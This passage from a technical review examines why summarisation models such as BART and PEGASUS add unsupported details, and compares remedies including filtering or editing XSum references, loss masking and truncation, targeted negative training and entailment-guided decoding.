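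When the name of the French sprinter Antoine Richard was changed to Naoki Tsukahara in a source text, BART fine-tuned on XSum wrote that he was "born in Tokyo, Japan to a Japanese father and French mother". The text still described a "former athlete from France" who had been French champion five times.

The researchers sampled 400 altered biographies for each pair of countries and counted how often a summary gave the nationality associated with the new name. They also had BART, before fine-tuning, complete sentences of the form "[Name] is a citizen of …".

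| Origin of the inserted name | Pretrained BART guesses the country | BART trained on XSum: wrong nationality | PEGASUS trained on XSum: wrong nationality |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Americas | 14.3% | 2.8% | 0.6% |
| Europe | 54.5% | 13.1% | 1.4% |
| Asia | 71.2% | 27.1% | 4.6% |
| Africa | 35.3% | 3.7% | 1.6% |

The more easily the pretrained model could guess a country from a name, the more often the summariser got the nationality wrong. The rank correlation across countries was about 0.8 for both models. Memorised biographies probably don't explain this, because names from outside Wikipedia gave a similar pattern. With these names, the error rate was 2% for France and 4% for Germany, but 26% for China and 32% for Vietnam.

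Fine-tuning affected how often the association appeared in the summary. BART made fewer of these errors when fine-tuned on CNN/Daily Mail or the New York Times than on XSum, although the same nationalities remained the worst affected. PEGASUS made fewer than BART on the same XSum data, apparently because it copied longer passages from the biographies. The errors therefore don't depend only on XSum's references, and a model's tendency to reword may matter as much as its tendency to add facts.

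Changing fewer of BART's parameters during fine-tuning also reduced errors. Adapters, one such method, cut the overall error rate on XSum from 12.9% to 6.7%, while ROUGE-L dropped only from 36.4 to 35.1. The pattern across regions again stayed the same. *AdvSumm* (2025) describes a form of adversarial training that lowered BART's error rates for Asian nationalities, though the rates for a few pairs of countries rose slightly.

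The experiment shows a weakness in judging additions only by whether they are true. If a sprinter with a Japanese name is Japanese, the association produces the correct nationality, and an annotator would record a harmless addition. If the sprinter is French, the same association produces an error, even though the text gives the correct nationality. Such errors mainly affect people whose names suggest a country other than their own.

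### True additions in newer benchmarks

Recent work has not settled the dispute, but *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) proposes that an evaluation should specify which source counts as the truth and what happens when sources conflict. In its example of a news summary, the article is the only authority and outside knowledge cannot override it. Under that rule, the name "Jean-Claude" is unsupported, though it would pass if the evaluation also accepted an encyclopedia as a source.

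*HALoGEN* (2025), a benchmark for large language models, counts an unsupported statement as hallucinated even if it is correct. It also found that the vast majority of the models' summarisation errors did not come from adding an outside fact, so true additions may matter less for these models than they did for BART on XSum.

Annotators for *FaithBench* (2024) judged summaries by ten large language models and could label a hallucination "benign" or "questionable" instead of simply wrong. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) explains that "benign" meant the information was absent from the article but supported by world knowledge. FaithBench covers 75 articles on which automatic detectors had often disagreed, so it cannot show how common such additions are in general.

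FaithBench's annotators agreed poorly on which hallucinations were benign or questionable, whereas Cao's annotators agreed well about names in BART's summaries. A first name or a job title is easy to look up, but it is harder to decide whether a broader statement is common knowledge or goes beyond the article in a way that matters.

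## Removing or rewriting the faulty reference summaries

If models add unsupported details because the reference summaries they were trained on contain them, removing or correcting those references should reduce the problem. Some researchers have dropped faulty article-summary pairs from the training data. Others have edited the references, or kept them and labelled each pair by how well the article supports the summary.

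### Dropping references with missing names

Nan and colleagues used their name-matching program to filter reference summaries. If a person, place or organisation in a reference did not occur in the article, the program deleted the sentence that mentioned it. An XSum reference has only one sentence, so deleting it removed the whole article-summary pair. This left 135,155 of XSum's 203,540 training pairs, or 66%. The same filter kept 93% of the pairs in Newsroom and nearly all of those in CNN/Daily Mail.

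The researchers fine-tuned BART on the full and the filtered training sets, five times each. Filtering raised the share of names in BART's summaries that occur in the article from 93.6% to 98.2%, while ROUGE-1 fell only from 45.6 to 45.4. For an article about a study of coffee drinkers in Italy and the Netherlands, the model trained on the full set compared them with people in "the UK", which the article never mentions. The model trained on the filtered set left the comparison out.

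Both models summarised only the 7,574 test articles that contain every name in their reference summaries. Nan and colleagues chose this set because a model tested on the full set can earn credit for guessing a name missing from the article. But the choice also hides some of the filter's effect. In *Improving the Faithfulness of Abstractive Summarization via Entity Coverage Control*, Zhang, Yavuz and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment, apparently on the full test set. The share of names found in the article rose from 54.1% to 70.5%, and ROUGE-1 fell from 44.8 to 42.2. Their percentages are much lower than Nan's, probably because their formula seems to require the whole name to match, whereas Nan's program accepted any part of it.

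Some of the 2.6-point loss may reflect better behaviour, because a model that has stopped guessing cannot match names in the reference summaries that are missing from the articles. Wan and Bansal make the same point about their own ROUGE scores, as does *PrefixNLI* (2025), whose more faithful generation method also lowered ROUGE-L on XSum. However, none of these comparisons shows how much of the loss comes from fewer guesses and how much from worse summaries, and a model trained on a third less data may also be slightly worse at summarising.

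The filter misses many unsupported details because name matching cannot catch a date, number or event that is missing from the article. If only 23% of the training references are faithful, as in the 2020 annotation, at least 65% of the pairs left after filtering still have unsupported content.

### Filtering with error detectors

Guo and colleagues used three detectors that assess the whole reference: BERTScore, BARTScore and DAE, Goyal and Durrett's detector. BERTScore compares each word of the reference with the most similar word in the article. BARTScore is based on the probability that a BART model assigns to the reference given the article. On the summaries that Pagnoni's group had annotated, DAE was the best of the three at catching information from outside the article but did poorly on other errors, so the researchers combined the three.

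The SummFC dataset excludes every pair that any of the detectors scored in the lowest quarter. It keeps 118,427 of XSum's 204,045 training pairs (58%). If the detectors' scores had been independent, only 42% would have remained. Because each detector removes a quarter of the pairs whatever their quality, the filter also cut almost half of CNN/Daily Mail. By the standard of the 2020 annotation, at least 60% of the remaining XSum pairs must still be faulty.

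The researchers then fine-tuned a small BART separately on all the pairs, on the SummFC selection and on a random selection of the same size. Higher scores are better in every column.

| Training pairs | BERTScore | BARTScore | DAE | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.8944 | −2.452 | 0.420 | 21.8 |
| SummFC selection | 0.8982 | −2.383 | 0.447 | 21.5 |
| Random selection | 0.8973 | −2.386 | 0.413 | 20.3 |

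Training on a random selection produced about three quarters of the filter's gain on BERTScore and nearly all of its gain on BARTScore. Only the DAE score was clearly better with the filter than with the random selection. Guo and colleagues take the random selection's gains as further evidence that too much erroneous data is harmful. But a random selection contains the same proportion of errors as the full set, so the gains more likely came from training for fewer steps. Goyal and colleagues had found that BART makes more errors the longer it trains on XSum.

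The same table shows that filtering wasted little useful data. Discarding 42% of the pairs at random lowered ROUGE-2 by 1.5 points, whereas discarding the pairs that the detectors rated worst lowered it by 0.3. The researchers calculated ROUGE on a filtered test set, as Nan's group did.

A larger problem is that Guo and colleagues used the same detectors to choose the training data and to evaluate the results. A model trained on references that DAE rates as faithful will tend to produce summaries that DAE rates as faithful, including any faulty ones it misses. They acknowledge that they had no human evaluation. Their one metric that was not part of the filtering was BLANC, which measures how much a summary helps a language model fill in words hidden in the article. It rose only from 0.0732 to 0.0738.

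Gehrmann, Adewumi and colleagues (2021) filtered XSum much more heavily for *The GEM Benchmark*, using a BERT classifier trained on the 500 references that Maynez's annotators had marked. They kept a pair only if the classifier gave it a probability above 0.8 of being faithful. The paper reports that this left about 25,000 pairs, 11% of XSum. About 22,500 of those would be for training if the original proportions held. Of the three filters, only this one removes enough pairs that the remaining dataset could be mostly faithful, but that depends on a classifier that had little more than a hundred faithful references to learn from.

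The effect of training on the subset is unknown. Guo and colleagues point out that nobody on the GEM project compared a model trained on it with one trained on the full data. GEM's current data card describes the full, unfiltered dataset, so a paper that reports results on "GEM's XSum" could have used either version.

### Editing the references

Dropping a pair discards the supported part of the reference along with the unsupported part. Wan and Bansal kept every pair and edited the references. Their program finds names, dates and numbers in the reference that match nothing in the article. It can replace each one with a similar detail from the article, remove it along with the words that depend on it, or combine the two methods by replacing what it can and removing the rest.

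One reference reads "Former Arsenal midfielder Mikel Arteta has taken up a coaching role at Manchester City." The article uses only the name "Arteta" and doesn't support the name of his new club. The combined method cuts the reference to "Former Arsenal midfielder Arteta has taken up a coaching role." The shorter sentence is less informative, but a model can learn to write it from the article alone. On other references, removal can produce ungrammatical sentences.

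The researchers tested each kind of edit on the full training set, starting from their own version of PEGASUS, and used Goyal and Durrett's detector to estimate the errors.

| References used for training | Summaries with an error | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 59.3% | 33.0 |
| Details replaced | 55.1% | 32.5 |
| Details removed | 39.9% | 30.4 |
| Combined | 39.0% | 31.2 |

Replacement alone does little, presumably because most missing details have no counterpart in the article. Removal does most of the work.

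In the experiment on small numbers of pairs, Wan and Bansal changed the references and the training objective together, so their effects could not be separated. Here they also tested the objective without the edits, and it lowered the error rate by less than two points, compared with 20 points for the edits. Combining both with a change to the model's input brought the error rate to 38.7%, hardly better than the edits alone. This is the clearest evidence so far that the references cause many of the errors, though the edited references also contain fewer details, which gives the model fewer chances to be wrong.

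Human raters confirmed the improvement, but the gain was smaller than the detector's. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged summaries of 100 articles and rated 39.7% of the complete system's summaries factual, compared with 24.7% for a small BART trained on the original references, a gain of 15 points. According to the detector, the share of summaries without an error had risen 22 points, from 39% to 61%. The workers rated 58.7% of the complete system's summaries informative and 61.3% of BART's, a difference that was not statistically significant.

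Editing rules that match names cannot repair a reference whose central event is missing from the article. *Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization* (2022) describes a model that rewrites whole sentences. It uses hospital records, with the doctor's account of a patient's stay as the reference and the notes written before discharge as the source. By the paper's criteria, 59% of the reference sentences lacked support, so filtering would have left little to train on. The paper argues that Nan's filter worked because it left 135,000 pairs in XSum, and that filtering does harm when a dataset is smaller or of lower quality.

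Nobody had examples of faulty sentences paired with corrections, so the researchers created them. They took reference sentences that the notes supported and had a model corrupt them by swapping medical terms and rewriting passages. They then trained a second model to recover the original sentence from the corrupted one and the relevant notes, and used it to rewrite the reference sentences that the notes did not support. One such sentence said that a patient had received two cough medicines that the notes never mention. The rewritten version still mentions the cough, but removes the medicines and adds the breathing support described in the notes.

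Summarisers trained on the rewritten references were more faithful, informative and fluent than those trained on the original or filtered ones, in both automatic and human evaluations. XSum may be harder to repair because its articles can omit the summary's main event as well as details about it. When the article doesn't mention the police car that hit the jogger, the rewritten summary has to be about something else.

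*Improving Factual Error Correction for Abstractive Summarization via Data Distillation* (2024) uses the pairs that a filter rejects. The filter again consists of three detectors. In some of the rejected references, the researchers replaced the factual details with a placeholder for an unknown word. They then used these references to help train a model that corrects finished summaries, apparently so that it could flag a doubtful detail instead of guessing a replacement.

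### Labelling pairs instead of dropping them

Zhang and colleagues kept the references unchanged and told the model how reliable each one was. They sorted the XSum training pairs into three groups of about equal size by the share of the reference's names that occur in the article. During training, they put a marker for low, medium or high support before each article. For new articles, they always used the "high" marker. The model still learned from every reference, but it could associate the invented names with the other markers.

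The labels raised the share of names found in the article from 54.1% with ordinary BART to 59.4%, and lowered ROUGE-1 from 44.8 to 43.8. In the same comparison, Nan's filter raised the share of names three times as much but lowered ROUGE more than twice as much. On a separate check based on questions and answers, the labels scored 26.5 and the filter 26.7, compared with 22.5 for ordinary BART.

Four expert annotators also judged summaries of 50 articles. They rated 28% of the labelled model's summaries faithful and 15% of BART's. The share of summaries with extrinsic errors fell from 54% to 41%, while the share with intrinsic errors hardly changed, from 39% to 37%. We would expect this if the references mainly teach models to add information, and misreading the article is a separate problem. But the sample is small, and the annotators did not judge the filtered model.

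The markers also allow a comparison within a single trained model. With the "low" marker, 51.3% of the names in its summaries occurred in the article, eight percentage points fewer than with "high", so the model had learned the difference between the groups. ROUGE-1 was 44.0 with "low" and 43.8 with "high", so scoring against XsUM's references slightly favored the less faithful style. The model's summaries contained about as many names as BART's, so it did not become more accurate by avoiding them.

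### The same repairs on XL-Sum and XWikis

In *Multilingual Summarization with Factual Consistency Evaluation* (2023), the published version of *mFACE*, Aharoni, Narayan and colleagues tested filtering and labelling on the BBC dataset XL-Sum in 45 languages. An entailment model estimated the probability that each reference summary followed from its article, and a pair passed if that probability was at least 0.5. In English, 60% of 306,522 pairs passed, but the average over the languages was 41%, and Scottish Gaelic was left with 557 pairs.

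The researchers fine-tuned a large multilingual model separately on all the pairs, on only those that passed, and on all the pairs marked as passing or failing. From each training run they saved the version with the best ROUGE score on development data and the version with the best entailment score. Three people judged each summary, for 100 articles in each language.

| Training pairs | Version chosen by | Entailment score | Fully supported, according to people | ROUGE-L |
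|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | ROUGE | 64.3 | 44% | 33.7 |
| Filtered | ROUGE | 72.2 | 46% | 34.0 |
| Labelled | ROUGE | 72.2 | 49% | 33.0 |
| Random, same number as filtered | ROUGE | 69.6 | – | 33.4 |
| All | entailment | 67.8 | 47% | 33.2 |
| Filtered | entailment | 76.5 | 52% | 33.0 |
| Labelled | entailment | 71.4 | 47% | 33.3 |

The rise from 44% to 52% that Aharoni and colleagues emphasise reflects both the filter and a different way of choosing which version of the model to use. Among versions chosen in the same way, the filter added two points with one selection method and five with the other. The versions chosen by entailment came from earlier in training, which again fits the finding that models become less faithful as fine-tuning goes on. Even without a filter, choosing the earlier version raised the human rating by three points.

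The random selection produced about two thirds of the filter's gain in entailment score, much as it did on XSum, but nobody rated the summaries of the model trained on it by hand. Labelling did better than filtering in one human comparison and worse in the other, so the study does not show which is better. Neither method lowered ROUGE much, and raters found the filtered model's summaries slightly more informative.

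Guo's filter gave similar results on English XL-Sum. It kept 53% of the pairs, raised the DAE score from 0.470 to 0.512 and lowered ROUGE-2 from 21.0 to 20.8. A random selection of the same size lowered the DAE score to 0.461.

Like XSum, XWikis takes its reference summaries from the openings of articles, but it pairs the opening paragraph of a Wikipedia article in one language with the body of the corresponding article in another. Annotators found that 37% to 48% of the reference sentences, depending on the languages, were not supported by the source. Zhang and Perez-Beltrachini (2024), in *Leveraging Entailment Judgements in Cross-Lingual Summarisation*, used an entailment-based detector to drop the worst 10% of pairs, or 20% where the source was Chinese. All the summaries were in English.

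For French sources, the same detector's score for the model's summaries rose from 38.1 to 46.7, compared with 41.0 when the researchers dropped pairs at random. For German, Chinese and Czech sources, the score rose by less than two points. ROUGE-L fell by only about 0.1 in each case. Human ratings of faithfulness, on a scale from 1 to 4, rose only slightly, from 2.10 to 2.15 for French and from 2.06 to 2.23 for Chinese. These ratings cover only 20 articles per language, and agreement among the raters was poor.

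A scheme that kept all the pairs did better, with ratings of 2.96 and 3.11. It labelled the unsupported sentences and penalized the model for giving their words a high probability. When the researchers removed part of the labelling but kept the penalty, the detector's score rose for French and German and fell slightly for Chinese and Czech. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the penalty, which changes the training loss, rather than from the labels.

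### Whether the repairs only teach copying

Models trained on a repaired dataset may be more faithful simply because they copy more from the article. The filters could cause this, since detectors tend to give high scores to wording close to the article. Guo and colleagues attribute CNN/Daily Mail's high scores to its low level of abstraction. The same tendency would favour the less abstractive references within XSum. They also checked that their filter does not favour short references, and the average length stayed at 23 words, but length does not reliably show how much a reference copies.

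Zhang and Perez-Beltrachini measured copying directly on the part of XWikis where both texts are in English. As they raised the share of dropped pairs from 10% to 40%, the detector's score for the model's summaries rose from 47.7 to 55.4, but the share of novel bigrams fell from 49% to 43%. Some of the improvement therefore probably came from copying.

A summariser should copy names such as "Dusmatov" from the article, so a higher share of names from the article does not mean less paraphrase. The objection to copying is stronger against detectors that score every word.

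Wan and Bansal used Ladhak and colleagues' comparison to test whether their system was more faithful than its amount of copying would predict. In human ratings, it was more faithful than BART becomes just by training on more extractive references. But the test used Gigaword, where few references need repair. The detector found errors in 19.3% of the system's summaries there and 19.7% of BART's, so the test is weak evidence on whether copying explains the much larger improvement on XSum.

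## Changing the training loss or the decoding instead of the data

Some researchers have kept all the reference summaries unchanged and adjusted how much each word counts in training. Others correct a model after training or steer it while it generates a summary.

### Giving unsupported words no weight

Goyal and Durrett trained BART on XSum's references but ignored the words that their detector, DAE, judged unsupported. For a reference S with the tokens S₁ to Sₙ and a source article D, their training maximises

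$$L=\sum_{i=1}^{n}M_i\,\log p(S_i\mid D,S_1,\ldots,S_{i-1})$$

where Mᵢ is 1 if the detector accepts the word and 0 if it does not. If every Mᵢ is 1, this is ordinary likelihood training.

The mask removes the reward for predicting an unsupported word but does not penalise the prediction. This can still teach a model to leave a detail out, as the invented rugby reports show. When 20% of the references omit the club's division, a model trained normally still writes "Division One". With the division names masked, only the references that omit the division contribute to the loss at this point, so the loss is lowest when the model gives omission a probability of 100%. If every reference names a division, however, the masked loss is the same whatever the model predicts there, and the prediction depends on what the model has learnt elsewhere.

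This can work with an imperfect detector, but the detector's mistakes matter. DAE flags a word as unsupported if any of the word's grammatical links to other words fails its check. Goyal and Durrett trained it on 2,000 of the summaries that Maynez's annotators had marked. On the other 500, the version they used for masking found 84% of the words the annotators had marked as unsupported, but 38% of the words it flagged were ones the annotators had not marked. These figures somewhat overstate the detector's accuracy, because the researchers picked that version by its results on the same 500 summaries.

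They then trained three models on 50,000 XSum pairs each, all starting from a BART already trained on XSum. One was trained normally, one with the mask, and one with loss truncation, which ignores whole pairs that the model predicts poorly. They used DAE to check the models' summaries of about 11,000 test articles, and seven Amazon Mechanical Turk workers judged each model's summaries of 50 articles.

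| Training | Words with an error (DAE) | Summaries with an error (DAE) | Rated factual by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.2% | 74.0% | 37.4% |
| Loss truncation | 31.1% | 70.9% | 39.1% |
| Masked | 23.7% | 61.4% | 46.5% |

The same detector, DAE, chose the masked words and scored the results, so a model could improve its score by learning to match DAE's labels, including the wrong ones. The human ratings are therefore the more important evidence. They rose by nine points, while DAE's error rate for summaries fell by nearly 13. But the ratings cover only 50 articles, so the standard error of each rating could be as high as seven points, though comparing the models on the same articles reduces the uncertainty.

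Both DAE and the workers found errors in most of the masked model's summaries. The instructions warned the workers that most claims would be at least mildly incorrect, which may have lowered the ratings but gave them no reason to favour one model. All three summaries in the sample task contain errors. The article reports that Dilma Rousseff had left the presidential residence after Brazil's senate removed her from office. One summary puts the residence in Rio de Janeiro, another puts it in "the capital, brussels", and the third says Rousseff left hours after being sworn in for a second term.

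### Using the model's own loss to find faulty references

Loss truncation needs neither the detector that masking depends on nor the human annotations that DAE depended on. Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, studied a summarisation dataset whose references are titles. Titles that required new facts had an average loss of 34.3, compared with 20.5 for titles that followed from the text. More than 80% of the examples with a loss above 40 required some invention. For instance, if a title adds the word "Thursday", a model can give that word a high probability only if it also often invents dates for other texts.

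Their method keeps a running record of the losses and ignores any pair above a cutoff, such as the highest 20%:

$$L_{\text{trunc}}=\begin{cases}L & \text{if } L<\text{cutoff}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here L is the loss for the whole reference. *Guarding Text Generation Models against Data Noise with Error Norm Truncation* (2023) gives another reason to ignore such examples. A word with a very low probability causes a very large change to the model's parameters, so a faulty reference can have more influence than a good one.

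Ignoring some of the training pairs can't achieve much on XSum because too many of its references are faulty. If 77% of them have unsupported content, as in the 2020 annotation, then ignoring a fifth of the pairs would leave 71% of the rest faulty, even if every ignored pair were faulty. Ignoring half would leave at least 54%.

Goyal and colleagues trained BART normally for 5,000 steps, then for the next 5,000 ignored the half of the training pairs with the highest average loss. The model made no fewer errors than one with ordinary training. They think this is because errors are local, with perhaps three or four wrong words in a summary of 20, so averaging the loss over the whole summary hides them.

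### Dropping single words from the loss

Goyal and colleagues therefore applied the cutoff to tokens. Training is again normal for the first 5,000 of 10,000 steps, which gives the model time to learn what it can predict from the article. After that, a token counts toward the training loss only if its own loss is below a threshold. The threshold is the median loss of the last 10,000 tokens, so it falls as the model improves and excludes about half of all tokens at any stage. The method relies on their earlier finding that BART learns supported words sooner and predicts them with more confidence.

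One training article is about Lam, a 28-year-old rugby player who joined his club in 2014 and has turned down interest from elsewhere to re-sign. In the reference summary, "Bristol flanker Jack Lam" signs "a new two-year contract with the Championship club until 2018". BART's tokenizer splits "flanker" into two tokens. The table shows which tokens still counted toward the loss at three points after the threshold took effect.

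| Token | After 5,000 steps | After 7,000 steps | After 9,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bristol | dropped | counted | counted |
| flank | dropped | dropped | dropped |
| -er | counted | counted | counted |
| Jack | dropped | dropped | dropped |
| Lam | counted | counted | counted |
| two | dropped | dropped | dropped |
| year | counted | counted | counted |
| Championship | dropped | dropped | dropped |
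| club | counted | dropped | counted |
| until | dropped | dropped | dropped |
| 2018 | dropped | dropped | dropped |

The method drops Lam's first name, his position, the club's division and the year the contract ends, none of which the article gives. It keeps "year" because its loss is low. The model predicts each token from the true words before it, and after "two-" in a sentence about a new contract, the next word is almost certainly "year". The method keeps "-er" after "flank" for the same reason. Keeping these tokens probably does little harm, because they teach the model how to finish a detail it has already started with "two" or "flank".

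The researchers class "two" as unsupported, but this is debatable, since Lam says in the article that "two more years takes me up to 30". "Bristol" is a clearer mistake, because the article names the club. A summary can open in many ways, so its first word is hard to predict even when the article supports it. *Guarding Text Generation Models against Data Noise with Error Norm Truncation* objects more generally that a low probability may only mean that many continuations are possible.

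After the threshold took effect, the model's error rate dropped below that of ordinary training, while its ROUGE scores and copying stayed about the same. DAE was again used to score the summaries, but it wasn't used in training, so this result is less circular than the one for masking. However, no people rated the summaries. In one published example, the news story is about Australia's consumer watchdog taking Apple to court over its iPad advertising. Ordinary BART wrote that Australia was "the first country where the new iPad does not work on a 4G network". With token-level truncation, it wrote "Apple has been accused of misleading Australians about the new iPad", which is vaguer but correct.

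The method also works in reverse. When the researchers trained on CNN/Daily Mail and dropped the tokens with the lowest loss, which are mostly copied words, the model's summaries became much more abstractive.

### When high loss does not mark unsupported words

*On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation* (Flores and Cohan, 2024) tests loss truncation on XSum and four other datasets. It also tests a version that still drops whole pairs but sums the loss only over entities (names, dates and numbers). For comparison, Flores and Cohan removed every pair whose reference had an entity that a program could not find in the article, which left 110,745 of XSum's 204,045 training pairs.

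| Training on XSum | Summaries with an unsupported entity | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.9% | 35.2 |
| Loss truncation | 72.6% | 36.4 |
| Loss truncation, entities only | 75.5% | 34.5 |
| Faulty pairs removed | 69.3% | 34.8 |

None of these methods helped much, and the finer version of truncation did worse than the original. Part of the reason is that the loss hardly separated good references from bad ones. After one pass through the data, the average loss was 0.049 for XSum references with an unsupported entity and 0.043 for the others. (Both figures are suspiciously low, since they imply that the model gave the right token a probability of about 95%. The averages may include the blank tokens that pad short texts.)

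On XSum, unsupported entities had a lower average loss (0.95) than supported ones (1.35), the opposite of the pattern that loss truncation relies on. Flores and Cohan write that unsupported entities generally have the higher loss, and this is true of the other four datasets. In summaries of medical reviews, for example, the averages were 1.59 for unsupported entities and 0.33 for supported ones. They suspect that truncation did badly on XSum because its references are so noisy.

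Their choice of starting model may matter more. Like Goyal and Durrett, they started from a BART already trained on XSum, the only one of the five datasets that the starting model had already been trained on. The model had therefore had the chance to learn which details BBC openings add, or to memorise them. Goyal and colleagues, by contrast, introduced their threshold halfway through a first, short training run, when the unsupported words still stood out.

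Some unsupported names are also easy to guess. One XSum reference reports a suspected arson attack on two tourist buses in Belfast. The article names only a Holiday Inn in Hope Street, but "Belfast" is a likely word in BBC news. A loss threshold catches words to which the model assigns low probability, so it may miss a detail like this one.

### What masking says about the cause

Masking tests what causes the errors more directly than filtering or editing does. A filter changes which articles the model reads, and Wan and Bansal's edits made the references shorter. In Goyal and Durrett's experiment, the ordinary and masked models started from the same BART, trained on the same number of XSum pairs and saw complete references, but differed in which words counted towards the loss. The masked model made fewer errors according to both people and DAE, which is good evidence that training on unsupported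 words causes some of a model's errors.

Copying could explain part of the difference. Unsupported words are usually also novel, and many of the supported words that DAE flagged by mistake were probably paraphrases. Removing both from the loss leaves a larger share of the training on words that occur in the article. Goyal and Durrett report neither ROUGE nor the amount of copying for these models. They also did not train a model that ignored the same number of words at random, a control that proved important for judging filters. The token-level study provides some evidence that copying is not the whole explanation, since its model made fewer errors without copying more. But its method drops words because they are hard to predict, and only some of those are unsupported.

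The size of the effect is also uncertain. Masking removed about a sixth of the faulty summaries, as measured by DAE. The references probably account for more than that, because the model had already trained on every unsupported word in XSum before the masked training began, and because DAE missed some unsupported words. None of these studies trained a model on XSum with a good mask from the start. Even a perfect mask would leave the errors caused by misreading the article or by the absence of its opening sentence.

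### Choosing among finished summaries

Generating several summaries and keeping the one the article best supports can also reduce errors, without further training of the summariser. In 2020, Maynez and colleagues tried this with summaries they had collected from four models, using an entailment model to pick the summary most likely to follow from each article. Annotators had already judged all the candidates, so the researchers could count how many of the chosen summaries were faithful.

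| Summaries | Faithful | Faithful or true | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTS2S, the best single model | 26.9% | 34.7% | 38.4 |
| Chosen by entailment | 31.5% | 38.6% | 35.9 |
| Chosen by entailment, after training on the annotations | 31.7% | 38.8% | 37.3 |

Picking one of the four summaries at random would have given a faithful one 23.5% of the time, so the entailment model improved the selection. Much of the loss in ROUGE arose because the entailment model often chose a summary from one of the other three models, which all had far lower scores than BERTS2S. Training the entailment model further on the annotators' judgements recovered about half of that loss but hardly improved faithfulness.

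Selection cannot help when every candidate is wrong. If the four models' errors were independent, about two thirds of the articles would have at least one faithful summary. The real share is probably lower, because an article that lacks its main event is difficult for all four models. Maynez and colleagues warn that a system could score well on entailment alone by copying the article's first sentence, which the article always entails. They recommend combining entailment with a measure such as ROUGE.

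### Training a model on its own mistakes

In *Towards Minimal Targeted Updates of Language Models with Targeted Negative Training*, Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi (2024) tried to remove a model's errors while changing as little else as possible. They trained T5, a small Google model, on XSum in the ordinary way and had it summarise the training articles. They then used Nan and colleagues' name-matching program to mark names in the summaries that did not appear in the articles.

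At each marked token, the new target is the old model's own set of probabilities, with the marked token set to zero and the rest scaled up to fill the gap:

$$p_{\text{new}}(x)\propto\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } x \text{ is marked}\\ p_{\text{old}}(x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Everywhere else, the aim is to keep the old probabilities. In the invented fire report, which names no city, suppose the old model gives 50% to "Leeds", 30% to "Bradford" and 20% to words that the article supports. Marking "Leeds" changes the target to 60% for "Bradford" and 40% for the supported words. "Bradford", now the most probable continuation, is still a guess, and removing it takes a second round in which it is marked as well. Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi acknowledge that the method can make similar unmarked words more common. Their answer is to repeat it, since the order of the corrections doesn't affect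 the target.

They compared it with two older penalties. Negative likelihood reverses the sign of the usual objective for a marked token, and unlikelihood maximises log(1 − p) instead of log p. Both make the marked token less likely without specifying which words should replace it. The table shows versions that cut the error rate by at least 75%, along with two models trained on filtered data. BLEU, another word-overlap score, measures how close the new summaries are to the old model's. The last two columns count obvious faults in about 11,300 test summaries.

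| Model | Summaries with an unsupported name | BLEU with the old summaries | Repeated words | Stray question marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original T5 | 21.3% | 100 | 76 | 0 |
| Negative likelihood | 3.1% | 32.8 | 1,297 | 92 |
| Unlikelihood | 3.4% | 50.3 | 127 | 324 |
| Targeted negative training | 3.7% | 49.2 | 99 | 67 |
| Retrained on filtered pairs | 9.4% | 35.9 | – | – |
| Trained further on filtered pairs | 13.6% | 48.0 | – | – |

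Targeted negative training removed far more unsupported names than filtering did and caused fewer obvious faults than the older penalties, but it also changed the wording of many summaries (a BLEU of 49). Other variants stayed closer to the original model but removed only some of the errors. On a one-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM 2, it was difficult to cut the error rate by more than half with this method.

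The program that marked the errors also scored the results, and no people rated the summaries. Counting names can miss other errors, as one of the paper's examples shows. The article is about a review of electoral fraud, which was told that someone had arrived at a London polling station with 500 postal votes. The original T5 wrote that a review of postal voting "in the UK" had found the system unsafe, and the program marked "UK" as unsupported, although the article mentions London and David Cameron. The model retrained on filtered pairs dropped "UK" but wrote that voters "were handed ballot papers" with a significant number of postal votes. The new summary garbles the story, although it is an improvement by the program's count.

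### Checking each word as the model writes

Entailment models normally judge complete sentences, when it is too late to choose a different name in the middle. *PrefixNLI* describes an entailment model for unfinished text. It treats the beginning of a sentence as supported if some sensible way of finishing it would follow from the article. To get training examples, the researchers had GPT-4 mark the first unsupported phrase in a summary. They labeled the text up to the start of that phrase as supported, and every longer stretch that included the whole phrase as unsupported.

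At each step, the summariser proposes its most probable next tokens, and the entailment model estimates the probability pᵢ that the text so far, with token i added, is supported. If pᵢ is below 0.5, the token's score ℓᵢ (the number that the summariser converts into a probability) changes to

$$\ell_i+5\,\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

The penalty makes a token with a pᵢ of 0.4 about eight times less likely relative to the others, and one with a pᵢ of 0.1 about 59,000 times less likely. Tokens with a pᵢ above 0.5 keep their scores, because in early tests a bonus for well-supported tokens made the summaries worse. In the paper's example, a model has written "Former goalkeeper" and is about to write "Jeremy", which the article does not support. The penalty makes the correct name, "Nicky", more likely than "Jeremy".

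The researchers tested the method with Llama models of three sizes on 2,500 XSum articles. They used MiniCheck, a separate and larger entailment model, to judge how many sentences in each summary the article supported.

| Llama model | Supported sentences, normal → checked | ROUGE-L, normal → checked | Seconds per summary, normal → checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 66.7% → 74.8% | 14.4 → 13.6 | 1.7 → 4.8 |
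| 3 billion | 76.2% → 82.4% | 14.3 → 14.1 | 3.1 → 5.4 |
| 8 billion | 81.5% → 87.0% | 14.9 → 14.5 | 5.3 → 7.2 |

The 3-billion-parameter model with checking did slightly better than the 8-billion-parameter model without it, and took about as long. An older method completes the whole summary for every candidate token and then checks the result. It raised the smallest model only to 70.9% and took nearly two minutes per summary. It can also reject a good token because of an error in the text generated after it.

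This evaluation is less circular than the one for masking, because different models guided and scored the summaries. GPT-4.1 also gave the checked summaries higher marks at every size. But both judges are language models, and the researchers had tuned the 0.5 threshold to get high MiniCheck scores. The method also needs the summariser's internal scores, which are often unavailable for models offered only through an online service.

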